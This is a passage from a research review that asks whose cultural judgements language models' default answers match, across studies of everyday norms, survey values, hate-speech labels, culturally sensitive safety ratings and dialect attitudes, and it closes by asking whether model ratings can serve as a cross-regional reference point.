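| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

A model's estimates for a single society were typically 0.19 to 0.23 points from the average of all 90 societies. The defaults were at least as far from that average, so they were not a world average. The United States was not near the average in the models' estimates either, ranking between 40th and 81st in closeness to it.

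The match with America specifically is less certain, and "English-speaking" describes these defaults at least as well as "American" does. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest societies, and Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to Australia than to the United States, but only by a hundredth of a point.

The survey ratings give a weaker result, with the United States only 4th to 24th in closeness to the default.

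The evidence therefore supports calling the default American in the sense that the models answer much as they do when asked about Americans. It gives weaker support to the claim that the default matches Americans' own ratings, because every model's default was closer to people's actual ratings in at least three other societies.

These results can differ because the models' estimates contain large errors. The default was within 0.20 points of a model's estimates for the United States, while the models' estimates for Western societies missed the survey ratings by 0.64 to 0.93 points on average. If a model wrongly estimates that Americans disapprove of some behaviour, a default close to that estimate will also differ from Americans' actual ratings.

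Even the ranks of 4th to 24th may be weak evidence about American judgements. Raw distances can be smaller for strict societies if the models' defaults are too low. They are also smaller for societies whose averages are as widely spread as the models' ratings, and these societies tend to be rich. Both effects can occur without any agreement about which behaviours are worse than others.

### Estimating American norms better than Americans

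The same research group had earlier found that models estimate American norms well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with the ratings that 555 Americans gave to 555 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average American rating than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 98.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

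However, the models estimated an average rating, while the participants gave their own, so a participant who sees nothing wrong with chewing gum in church counts as inaccurate for saying so. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, which makes their ratings estimates too.

A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed the difference by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages themselves. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, partly because people often gave extreme estimates. Averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate because people made different mistakes, but averaging the models' estimates helped little because their mistakes were similar. Combining estimates from people and models worked best.

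These successes are compatible with the weak results across 90 societies. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variance between scenarios, but the scenarios ranged from fighting in church to reading in one's own room. A model can put them in roughly the right order without knowing how Americans differ from Canadians. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* says that people across cultures mostly agree about such things and that the variation is subtle.

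A model can also estimate American norms better than most Americans do, even when its ratings are closer to another country's than to Americans' own. Many societies differ from each other by less than the models' typical error, so a few large mistakes can change which society is closest. GPT-4.5 made some very large mistakes. For example, it estimated that Americans would rate reading in church 2.73, but they rated it 6.43, perhaps because the Americans were thinking of Bibles and hymn books.

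### Where the WEIRD claim comes from

The idea that models are WEIRD rests mainly on surveys of values. Atari and colleagues used data from 94,278 people in 65 nations, taken from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Unlike the everyday-norms survey, this one is designed to use representative samples of adults, interviewed mostly at home. They asked an early GPT model each question 1,000 times and kept 262 variables, on subjects including religion, trust, politics and migration.

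One analysis grouped the model with the nations whose answers were most similar to its own. The United States and Uruguay were closest to the model, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest from it.

For each nation, the main analysis calculated a within-region correlation between people's average answers and the model's. These correlations fell with a nation's cultural distance from the United States (−0.70) and rose with its human development and income per person (0.85 for both). How well the model matched a nation's answers was therefore related to wealth at least as strongly as to cultural closeness to the United States.

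On two of the main dimensions along which populations differ, the GPT model was an outlier from all of them, so even the nation nearest to it may not be very similar. Atari and colleagues also gave the model a task in which people decide which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, go together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things of the same kind, here hair and beard, while people elsewhere more often pair things that they use together. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

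*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer questions and more countries. It took the ten questions behind the map of cultural values that Nguyen and Ahmad also used. One axis of the map runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. The map summarises the answers of people in 107 countries and territories, again from largely representative surveys. Tao and colleagues told five GPT models, in several wordings, to answer as "an average human being", and calculated where the answers would fall on the map.

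All five models fell towards the self-expression end, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4-turbo was nearest to the Netherlands, GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia, so none of these four models was nearest to the United States. The exact order of the closest countries means little, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that a change of tone can move some models on the same map by much more than the 0.01-unit difference between GPT-4o's distances from Finland and Andorra.

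Tao and colleagues then named a country in the prompt, which brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey answers for 71% of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

The Finnish result is the reverse of the American one for everyday norms. GPT-4o's default was very close to the answers of real Finns, but it must have been at least 2.23 units (2.43 − 0.20) from the model's own answers for Finland. A study that compared the default only with the model's regional answers would have ruled out Finland, even though the default matched the answers of real Finns best.

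The map's two axes also capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model and a country can share a position on the map and still have different answers to several questions.

### Later studies of values

Later studies added languages, questions and models from other companies. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked models questions in 11 languages, with and without naming a country. Naming a country and changing the language both moved the answers closer to those of people in the corresponding country, but the answers still leaned towards those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

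Japan's place on that list is surprising, and the way people use rating scales might partly explain it. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects, but progressive ones on matters such as social tolerance. Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese students choose the midpoint of a scale more often than Americans do. A model that mostly answers near the middle could therefore be close to Japanese averages without reflecting Japanese values.

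In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether prompting a model in a country's language is enough to make its answers match that country's survey results. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 things were, from 1 to 10, in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country. The prompts named no country, so the answers were the model's defaults in each language. These defaults matched survey averages best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

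The answers did vary between languages, but not in the way that people's answers vary between countries. WEIRD and other countries came closer together, while countries within each of those groups mostly stayed as far apart as before or moved slightly further apart. The pattern also depended on the subject:

- On cheating on taxes, dodging fares, taking bribes and claiming benefits dishonestly, the model condemned the behaviour in nearly every language.
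- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries.
- On political violence, they varied more between countries than people's answers did. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may have interpreted the term differently in different languages.

Some of the convergence was unavoidable, because prompts that differ only in language cannot produce different answers for countries that share a language, however much their people disagree. Egypt, Jordan and Iraq all used Arabic questionnaires, and most of Latin America used Spanish ones.

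*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares whole distributions of answers instead of averages. The researchers asked eight models what percentage of people would choose each option on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, then compared these estimates with the actual answers in 66 countries. Their alignment score is 1 when two distributions are identical and falls as answers have to move further along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

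For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the United States had the highest score (0.897), followed by Chile (0.895), Slovakia and Mongolia. Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) scored lowest, and China was also in the bottom six.

DeepSeek-R1's answers may have been close to those from Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia because people in these countries gave fairly typical answers. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the countries and calculated how close each country was to that average. These three were even closer to the average than to DeepSeek-R1, so any model with answers near the average would also match them well. This explanation is simpler than Liu and colleagues' speculation that the model learned about Slovakia and Mongolia, both unlikely sources of its values, indirectly through regional media.

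The United States was about as close to the average as to DeepSeek-R1, so the model's top score for the United States is not evidence of a special resemblance to Americans. Relative to the average, the model did lean towards some developed countries.

### Language or country?

The studies disagree about how best to move a model away from its default. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that naming a country helped more than using its language, and that doing both was no better than naming the country in an English prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the two methods helped about equally and that combining them helped more. The table gives their alignment scores for two countries, averaged over the eight models.

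| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |

The everyday-norms study falls between them. Its prompts always named the society, and switching to the local language still brought a modest gain. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues gave the models five worked examples before each question, in the language of the prompt, and asked for percentages instead of a single answer. None of the three studies found that naming the society, using the local language, or doing both made a model closely match people in every country.

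### Estimates of moral concern

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, tested GPT models' estimates of moral views in named countries instead of the models' default judgements. Their survey asked people in 48 countries about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The 90,802 participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5 (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models estimated how the average person in each country would answer the same questions.

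The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care in particular and underestimate purity. When prompted in local languages and compared with new samples from nine countries, the models still underestimated moral concern outside the West.

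The researchers call this stereotyping, but compression could produce the same pattern. If Western participants gave lower ratings than others, a model that made all the countries too alike would overestimate Western ratings and underestimate the others, without any prejudice. Acquiescence is another possible explanation, if it raises ratings more in Nigeria than in Canada and the models' estimates do not reflect that difference. Comparing the order of the six values within each country would avoid most of the problem with acquiescence.

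### Which countries are nearest

| Study | Questions | Compared with | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | 150 everyday scenarios | the models' own estimates | United States (three models), Australia (one) |
| Atari and colleagues | 262 variables | survey answers | United States, Uruguay |
| Tao and colleagues | 10 questions on values | survey answers | Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden or Australia, depending on the model |
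| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 63 questions on values | survey answers | Netherlands, Germany, United States, Japan |
| Vicario and colleagues | 13 moral questions | survey answers | English-speaking and Western European countries |
| Liu and colleagues | 144 questions on opinions | survey answers | United States, Chile, Slovakia, Mongolia (DeepSeek-R1) |

Across the studies, models' answers about values are closer to those of people in rich Western countries than to those of people in most of Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Comparing models with people is stronger evidence than comparing them with a model's own regional answers, because it uses what people said, mostly in representative surveys. The pattern also holds for models from several companies, including Chinese ones.

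The studies disagree about which country the models most resemble. The United States appears in most of the lists but is missing from the top of Tao and colleagues' rankings, and one test of typical answers weakens its lead in Liu and colleagues' study. The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Tao and colleagues' ten questions include homosexuality, abortion and the importance of God, on which northern Europeans are more liberal and secular than Americans. A model that gives tolerant answers to these questions will look Scandinavian, however it answers the rest of the World Values Survey. The results also depend on which countries each study includes, since Finland can rank nearest only where it is one of the options.

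### How far the results carry over

Nearly all these studies compare a model with a country's average, but very different populations can have the same average. Suppose people rate abortion on a scale from 1 to 10. If everyone in one country chooses a number near the middle, and half the people in another choose 1 and half choose 10, both countries average about 5.5. A model that answers 5 or 6 matches both averages, but hardly anyone in the second country would agree with it. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using distributions.

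Survey answers also go out of date. Tao and colleagues' data go back to 2005, and Liu and colleagues found that models match recent answers better than old ones. Asking a model to correct for the date would probably not help. Eriksson and colleagues had models estimate how norms in 26 societies had changed over 20 years, and compared the estimates with an older survey. Without the scenarios about headphones, which have become much more common, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates clearly correlated with the measured changes, at 0.35.

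Answering questions about values also differs from rating a face or a street. The ten questions behind the cultural map include how happy people are, how proud they are of their nationality and whether they have signed a petition. A Finn and a Jordanian answering the question about pride are judging two different nations, and a model has no nationality to be proud of. Such answers can place populations on a map, but they aren't judgements of the same item, so a model that answers these questions as Finns do won't necessarily rate the safety of streets as they do.

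The everyday scenarios come closer to giving everyone the same thing to rate, because the wording is the same for all participants. But participants still had to imagine the scene. People in Ghana and Sweden who rate singing at a funeral may be picturing very different funerals. When no society is named, a model's single rating also rests on an assumption about the kind of funeral.

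## Words and texts: models against raters from different countries

People who rate a written comment all read the same words, whereas people who rate an everyday scenario have to imagine the scene. Many ratings of comments already exist, because developers need people to label comments as hateful or acceptable before they can train or test a filter. If the raters come from several countries, a researcher can check which country's labels a model's default judgements match best.

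### Whose labels GPT-4 matched

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of this kind in *NLPositionality*. They used two existing datasets to select 300 short descriptions of behaviour, such as "Telling a woman what to do", and 300 statements that might be hate speech, favouring items likely to divide opinion. Visitors to LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves, rated how acceptable the behaviour was or whether the statement was hateful. The study had collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries by May 2023.

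The researchers grouped the raters by country, averaged each group's ratings of each item, and correlated the averages with several models' answers. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Where raters had lived longest | Ratings of behaviour | Correlation with GPT-4 | Ratings of hate speech | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.74 | 4,025 | 0.41 |
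| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.74 | 154 | 0.52 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.71 | 54 | 0.46 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.68 | 183 | 0.21 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.67 | 387 | 0.34 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.67 | 139 | 0.13 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.59 | 116 | 0.21 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.47 | 65 | 0.17 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.47 | 234 | 0.25 |

Santy and colleagues concluded that the datasets and models they tested align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. For GPT-4, the evidence of alignment with Western countries is weaker. Its judgements of behaviour matched those of the Confucian group (China, Japan and their neighbours) as well as those of the English-speaking group, and its judgements of hate speech matched the Confucian group's better.

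The low correlations further down the table may also come from having too few raters. English-speaking countries supplied nearly three-quarters of the ratings, or about 28 for each description of behaviour, whereas the African-Islamic group supplied about one. Agreement between single raters in that group was 0.20. Even if each description had two ratings from the group, the Spearman-Brown formula would give a reliability of 0.33 and a noise ceiling of 0.58. GPT-4's correlation of 0.47 is 81% of that ceiling. For the English-speaking group, the ceiling is 0.98, and GPT-4's correlation of 0.74 is 75% of it. These data are therefore not good evidence that GPT-4 agreed less with people in African-Islamic countries.

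Chance can also make a small group look like a close match. Santy and colleagues report that GPT-4's hate-speech labels correlated at 0.75 with those of people living in Baltic countries, but this figure comes from 14 ratings.

### Five countries that share a language

A fairer comparison needs similar numbers of raters in each country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Five people in each of Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post as hate or non-hate, and each country's label was the one most of its five raters chose. An older, mostly North American collection supplied 980 of the posts, and the other 600 came from the four countries other than the United States.

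All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom.

Most of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. A panel of five is small, and another five people from the same country would often reach a different verdict. Lee and colleagues measured this by drawing panels of five at random from all 25 raters of each post. Two random panels agreed on about 81% of posts, so dividing the raters by country added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average, though it added about seven for Singapore and South Africa. Even that gap may not be purely cultural, because the researchers recruited Singaporeans and South Africans through different companies.

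The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the same label as each country's raters, first with no country named in the prompt and then with a prompt about whether the post was hateful in that country.

| | United States | United Kingdom | South Africa | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| That country named | 80.3% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 73.3% |

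GPT-4 matched raters from Singapore worst. This result is clearer than the bias towards the core English-speaking countries that Lee and colleagues describe, because GPT-4 matched South African raters as well as Australian ones. Singaporean raters also agreed with one another least, which lowers the accuracy any model can reach, but this doesn't fully explain the result. On posts where all five of a country's raters agreed, GPT-4 gave the same label 95.3% of the time for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore.

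This pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-3.5 matched Singapore's labels slightly better than American ones, and its worst match was South Africa.

As with the emotional pictures, GPT-4 responded to the country it was given but did not use the information well. Naming a country never made the model more accurate for that country. It changed 6.5% to 8% of the labels, but no more of these changes were towards the country's own raters than away from them.

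### Offensive comments in eight regions

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered far more of the world, with 4,309 raters in 21 countries. Each of eight regions had at least 500 raters, with limits on the share of each gender and age group. Each person rated 40 English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The study compares human raters with each other, but its ratings were later used to test models.

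Agreement between raters was very low everywhere, partly because the researchers chose many of the comments for being divisive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters within a region agreed at 0.09 to 0.14, and raters from different regions at 0.09 to 0.11. Raters in Sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another 1.36 times as much as with outsiders, the highest ratio of the eight regions. In the Sinosphere, the region that includes China, the ratio was 1.00, meaning that raters agreed with one another no more than with outsiders.

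Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Most raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not in Western Europe, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa or the Indian region. Western and non-Western regions were therefore on both sides of the split. The split may not be stable, because with three raters and agreement of 0.13 between them, about 70% of the variance in a region's average ratings of comments is noise.

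Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Americans and Australians are unlikely to understand English comments less well than raters elsewhere, so they were probably more willing to admit confusion. If so, the ratings from other regions contain more guesses.

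### Separating culture from raters and items

In D3CODE, each person saw fewer than 1% of the comments. One region's average could be higher because its raters happened to get nastier comments, or because a few of them were very strict. A *multilevel model* separates these possibilities by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + strictness of the rater + severity of the item + error

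The model estimates one strictness value for every rater and one severity value for every item. Because of the strictness value, 40 ratings by one person do not count as 40 independent opinions. The researcher then adds a term for the rater's culture and tests whether it improves the model's fit to the ratings by more than chance would.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) applied this method to eight datasets. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 records for studies of harmful content that reported both the demographics and the countries of their raters, and only these eight qualified. They represented culture by zones, such as Catholic Europe or Latin America, from the cultural map on which Tao and colleagues had placed GPT models.

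Zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after the model accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The table shows the share of variance between raters that zone explained beyond those characteristics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. The last column gives the share of items that a separate rule classified as culturally sensitive.

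| What people rated | Variance between raters explained by zone | Culturally sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 18.5%* | |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (United States and India) | 6.5%* | 13.1% |
| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 4.8%* | 10.9% |
| Severity of 66 kinds of harmful content | 3.2%* | 3.0% |
| Hate speech (NLPositionality) | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| Hate speech (CREHate) | 1.1%* | 11.1% |
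| Safety of raters' own chatbot conversations | 1.1%* | |
| Harm in AI-generated images | −0.3% | 13.9% |

The average is about 5%, but it falls to about 2.7% without the first row. In that row's dataset, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so the model could not cleanly separate the effect of strict raters from that of worse images.

These percentages are also shares of only part of the variance in the labels. In CREHate, differences in strictness between raters make up only about 7% of the total variance, and zone explains about 1% of that 7%. As with faces, regional differences matter for averages over many people, but not for predicting a single rating.

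The culture term also measures only the overall level of a zone's ratings, because it adds the same amount to each of them, whatever the item. It would be significant if people in one zone simply avoided the bottom of the scale, and it would miss the difference between two zones that were equally strict but objected to different things.

### Culturally sensitive items

To find disagreements about particular items, Saakyan and colleagues looked for content that only one part of the world would call unsafe. They divided the cultural map into four quadrants along its two axes (traditional or secular, survival or self-expression). The rule has four steps:

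1. Keep a quadrant only if at least three of its people rated the item and they were not all of one gender or age group. Some datasets also required more than one ethnicity.
2. From those ratings, calculate the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe.
3. Multiply this by the probabilities that most people in each of the other quadrants would not.
4. Mark the item as culturally sensitive if the result is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

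One comment in D3CODE asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The calculation starts by treating every possible share of objectors in a quadrant as equally likely. When all five raters object, the probability that a majority of the quadrant would object is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.98. When none of the eight object, it is 0.5⁹, or 0.002. Counting only these two quadrants, the score is 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or 0.98, far above the threshold.

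Most of the items the rule marked were much less clear. On average, it marked about 10% of items at a threshold of 0.5, about 3% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9. The NLPositionality figure of 11.1% comes from a single item, because only nine items had enough raters in more than one quadrant.

Saakyan and colleagues take the 10% as a rough estimate of the unsafe content that a less diverse group of raters would miss. Some of it must be due to chance. Suppose every rater in two quadrants is as likely to call a comment unsafe as safe. With five raters in each quadrant, the rule would mark the comment as culturally sensitive about 30% of the time, or 7% with the stricter threshold. Applying the rule to random panels like those of Lee and colleagues would show how many items it marks when there is no cultural difference.

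Differences in how raters use the scale may explain more of the disagreement. In D3CODE, any rating above "not offensive at all" counted as unsafe, and 289 of the 485 sensitive items drew objections only from the traditional, survival quadrant. Raters in that quadrant rated about 60% of comments unsafe, compared with 37% in the secular, survival quadrant. They may find more comments offensive, or they may be less willing to choose the lowest answer.

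### Predicting each quadrant's verdict

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether models could predict which quadrants would call an item unsafe, using 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and the chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B on part of the data. They gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano a description of the four sets of values and asked them to answer as a rater from each quadrant.

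The score was F1, which combines the share of unsafe items that a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 can look high even for a useless model. If half of the items are unsafe, a model that labels every item unsafe scores 0.67.

On two of the datasets, all four models beat the strategy of labelling everything unsafe. On D3CODE, the only dataset with verdicts from all four quadrants, they did no better than this strategy for the secular/survival and traditional/self-expression quadrants.

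The models were small, and larger ones might do better. The two that the researchers trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and the other two ran with little reasoning. The verdicts were also unreliable, since some rested on three or four people who hardly agreed with one another. Even a perfect model of what people in a quadrant think would often have failed to predict them. And few people would describe themselves as belonging to a "traditional, survival" culture, so models may respond better to the name of a country.

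An easier task is to find the comments on which quadrants disagree, without identifying which quadrants object. The researchers trained Gemma and DeBERTa to distinguish culturally sensitive comments from ones that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Labelling every comment sensitive gives 0.67, and only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant.

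That is a small gain, but it could be enough for choosing which items people should rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are sensitive and the rest are safe, and that a model picks 72% of the sensitive comments and 28% of the safe ones. Of the 324 comments it picks, 72 (22%) are sensitive, compared with 10% in a random selection. In practice, the model would also pick comments that everyone finds unsafe, because training on sensitive comments trains it to detect those too. It would need new training for each kind of material, since models trained on D3CODE mostly failed on the other datasets.

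### Words that exist in one country

Naming Singapore made GPT-4 slightly worse at predicting Singaporean labels for hate speech, but a similar hint helped GPT-4o a great deal with Singaporean words. For *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words*, Siew, Chang and Wong (2025) had 297 students in Singapore rate 283 words and phrases from the country's colloquial English, such as *suay* (unlucky) and *sakar* (to flatter). Each student rated every item on one quality. GPT-4o rated the same items twice, first with a general prompt and then with one that called them "Singapore English". The table gives the correlations between its ratings and the students'.

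| | General prompt | "Singapore English" named | Spread of students' ratings across words | Spread of GPT-4o's, dialect named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (1 to 9) | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| Arousal (1 to 9) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.45 |
| Concreteness (1 to 5) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| Humour (1 to 5) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The most likely reason for the improvement is that the prompt made clear which word the model was rating. The students found "your head" the funniest item on the list, but a model that reads it as ordinary English will take it to mean only a part of the body. Adding a regional framing to a street photograph changes whose judgement the model has to predict, but here it changes what the item means. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o knew much of the vocabulary, but only weak evidence that it could predict how Singaporeans differ from other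 people in what they find pleasant or funny.

Humour ratings remained hard to match even when the prompt named the dialect. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the averages from two halves of the students correlated at 0.91. GPT-4o also rated the words about a point less arousing than the students did, and its arousal ratings were spread across a range twice as wide.

Few people outside the region know these words, so there is no second population with which to compare the default.

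### The emotional tone of Russian texts

Longer texts give the same order of difficulty as pictures and words, with valence easiest to rate. In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models in Russian what they thought about 500 people, places, events and groups from 12 post-Soviet countries. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then rated how favourable each answer's portrayal of its subject was (valence), how emotionally intense it was (arousal) and how powerful the subject appeared (dominance).

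To check the judges, 15 annotators rated 300 of the Russian answers, with three annotators per answer. The table compares the annotators' average rating with the average of the two judges. The last column corrects the correlation for noise in the annotators' ratings, estimated from how closely they agreed with one another.

| | Correlation with annotators | Agreement between annotators | Correlation corrected for noise |
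|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Arousal | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Dominance | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The judges are weak on arousal and dominance partly because the human raters disagreed with each other about these qualities. A clear gap remains even after the correction.

The judges' valence scores correlated highly with the annotators', but their average error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for arousal. For example, the judges gave an answer about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence of 0.90, apparently because of its diplomatic wording, while the annotators saw mixed feelings in it and gave it 0.43.

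The study doesn't compare annotators from different countries, so it can't show whether the judges would match readers in Uzbekistan better or worse than readers in Russia.

### Judging the speakers

People also judge speakers by the words they use. *Straattaal* ("street language") developed in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. For *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026), 83 native speakers of Dutch and seven models rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on the same scales from 0 to 100, such as from "young" to "old". The table shows the difference between the two ratings, which is positive where Straattaal fits the stereotype more than standard Dutch does.

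| Straattaal seems more... | People | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical of people with a migration background | 45.3 | 50.4 | 49.6 | −17.5 |
| negative | 44.4 | 5.8 | 9.9 | −9.5 |
| young | 42.0 | 23.2 | 21.7 | −16.5 |
| lower-class | 36.4 | 45.7 | 44.6 | −10.0 |
| typical of the Randstad, the urban west | 29.1 | 13.0 | 6.6 | 21.6 |
| male | 25.3 | 23.5 | 9.3 | −10.2 |

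Claude and GPT-5.1 came close to people's ratings of migration background and somewhat exaggerated the difference in class. Both understated how much younger and more negative Straattaal seemed to people.

Agreement looked much better when the researchers correlated the ratings of each variety separately. Across the seven models, these correlations ranged from 0.37 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1. Correlations for the differences between the two varieties ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. These figures are rough because they are based on only six qualities, but the everyday-norms study found a similar contrast.

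The model columns include more than the models' default judgements, because only a third of the prompts gave no perspective. Another third asked the model to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, and the rest as someone who doesn't. When answering as Straattaal users, the models rated Straattaal more positively than standard Dutch, which lowers the figures for "negative". If only the prompts without a perspective were counted, the average gap across the seven models would be about 25 points, still well below the 44 points for people.

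The perspectives also led the models to exaggerate a difference between groups, the opposite of flattening. On this question, the gap was 20.8 points larger among Dutch people who don't use Straattaal than among those who do. In the models' answers for the two groups, it was 68.1 points larger, more than three times the human difference. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 users and 42 non-users, and another 21 participants gave inconsistent answers about whether they used Straattaal.

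A model that matched the ratings more closely would not necessarily be better, because the ratings record a stereotype held by Dutch people. A model that reproduced it perfectly could judge a job applicant less suitable for writing *doekoe* instead of *geld* (money). Oldenhof and colleagues cite work on German dialects in which similar associations affected models' simulated hiring decisions.

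## Whether a model can serve as a reference point

So far, human ratings have served to test models. A researcher could also reverse the roles and use a model's ratings to compare people in different regions. A *reference point* is a fixed set of ratings against which the researcher compares several human samples, and default judgements are an obvious candidate because a model can rate thousands of items in an afternoon. The researcher could use the model's ratings in four ways:

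- as a common yardstick, by measuring how far each region's ratings are from the model's
- as a link between regions whose raters judged different items
- as an aid to a small human sample, by having the model rate the items that people had no time for
- as a substitute for a region's raters

Each use needs something different from the model, so a model may be good enough for one and useless for another.

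### A common yardstick

Suppose people in two regions rate the safety of the same streets from 0 to 10, and the averages are 5.0 in region A and 4.0 in region B. The table shows what happens when a researcher uses a model's average as the reference point for both.

| Model's average | Region A minus model | Region B minus model | Difference between regions | Region closer to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
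| 6.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | neither |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | B |

The difference between the regions is 1.0 whatever the model's average is, because the researcher subtracts the same number from both. Only the last column depends on that average. Reporting that region B "departs further from the AI baseline" would add nothing to the comparison of A with B, and it would treat the model's cultural position as normal.

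Distances from a model can also hide a difference between regions. If three regions average 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 and the model gives 4.0, the first and last regions are equally far from the model, although they differ the most from each other. Similarly, two regions' correlations with a model do not determine their correlation with each other. The researcher has both sets of human ratings and can calculate that correlation directly.

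A model could add something as a reference point only if the teams being compared showed people different streets. If a team in Chile and a team in Nigeria showed people the same streets, they would need only to publish their averages. Model ratings are cheap and would let the two teams work years apart, never exchange data, and still report their results relative to the same reference, but the midpoint of the scale would also allow this and is free. The model's ratings are also repeatable only if both teams use the same version and the same prompt, since Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes of format often moved models' answers further than countries typically differ.

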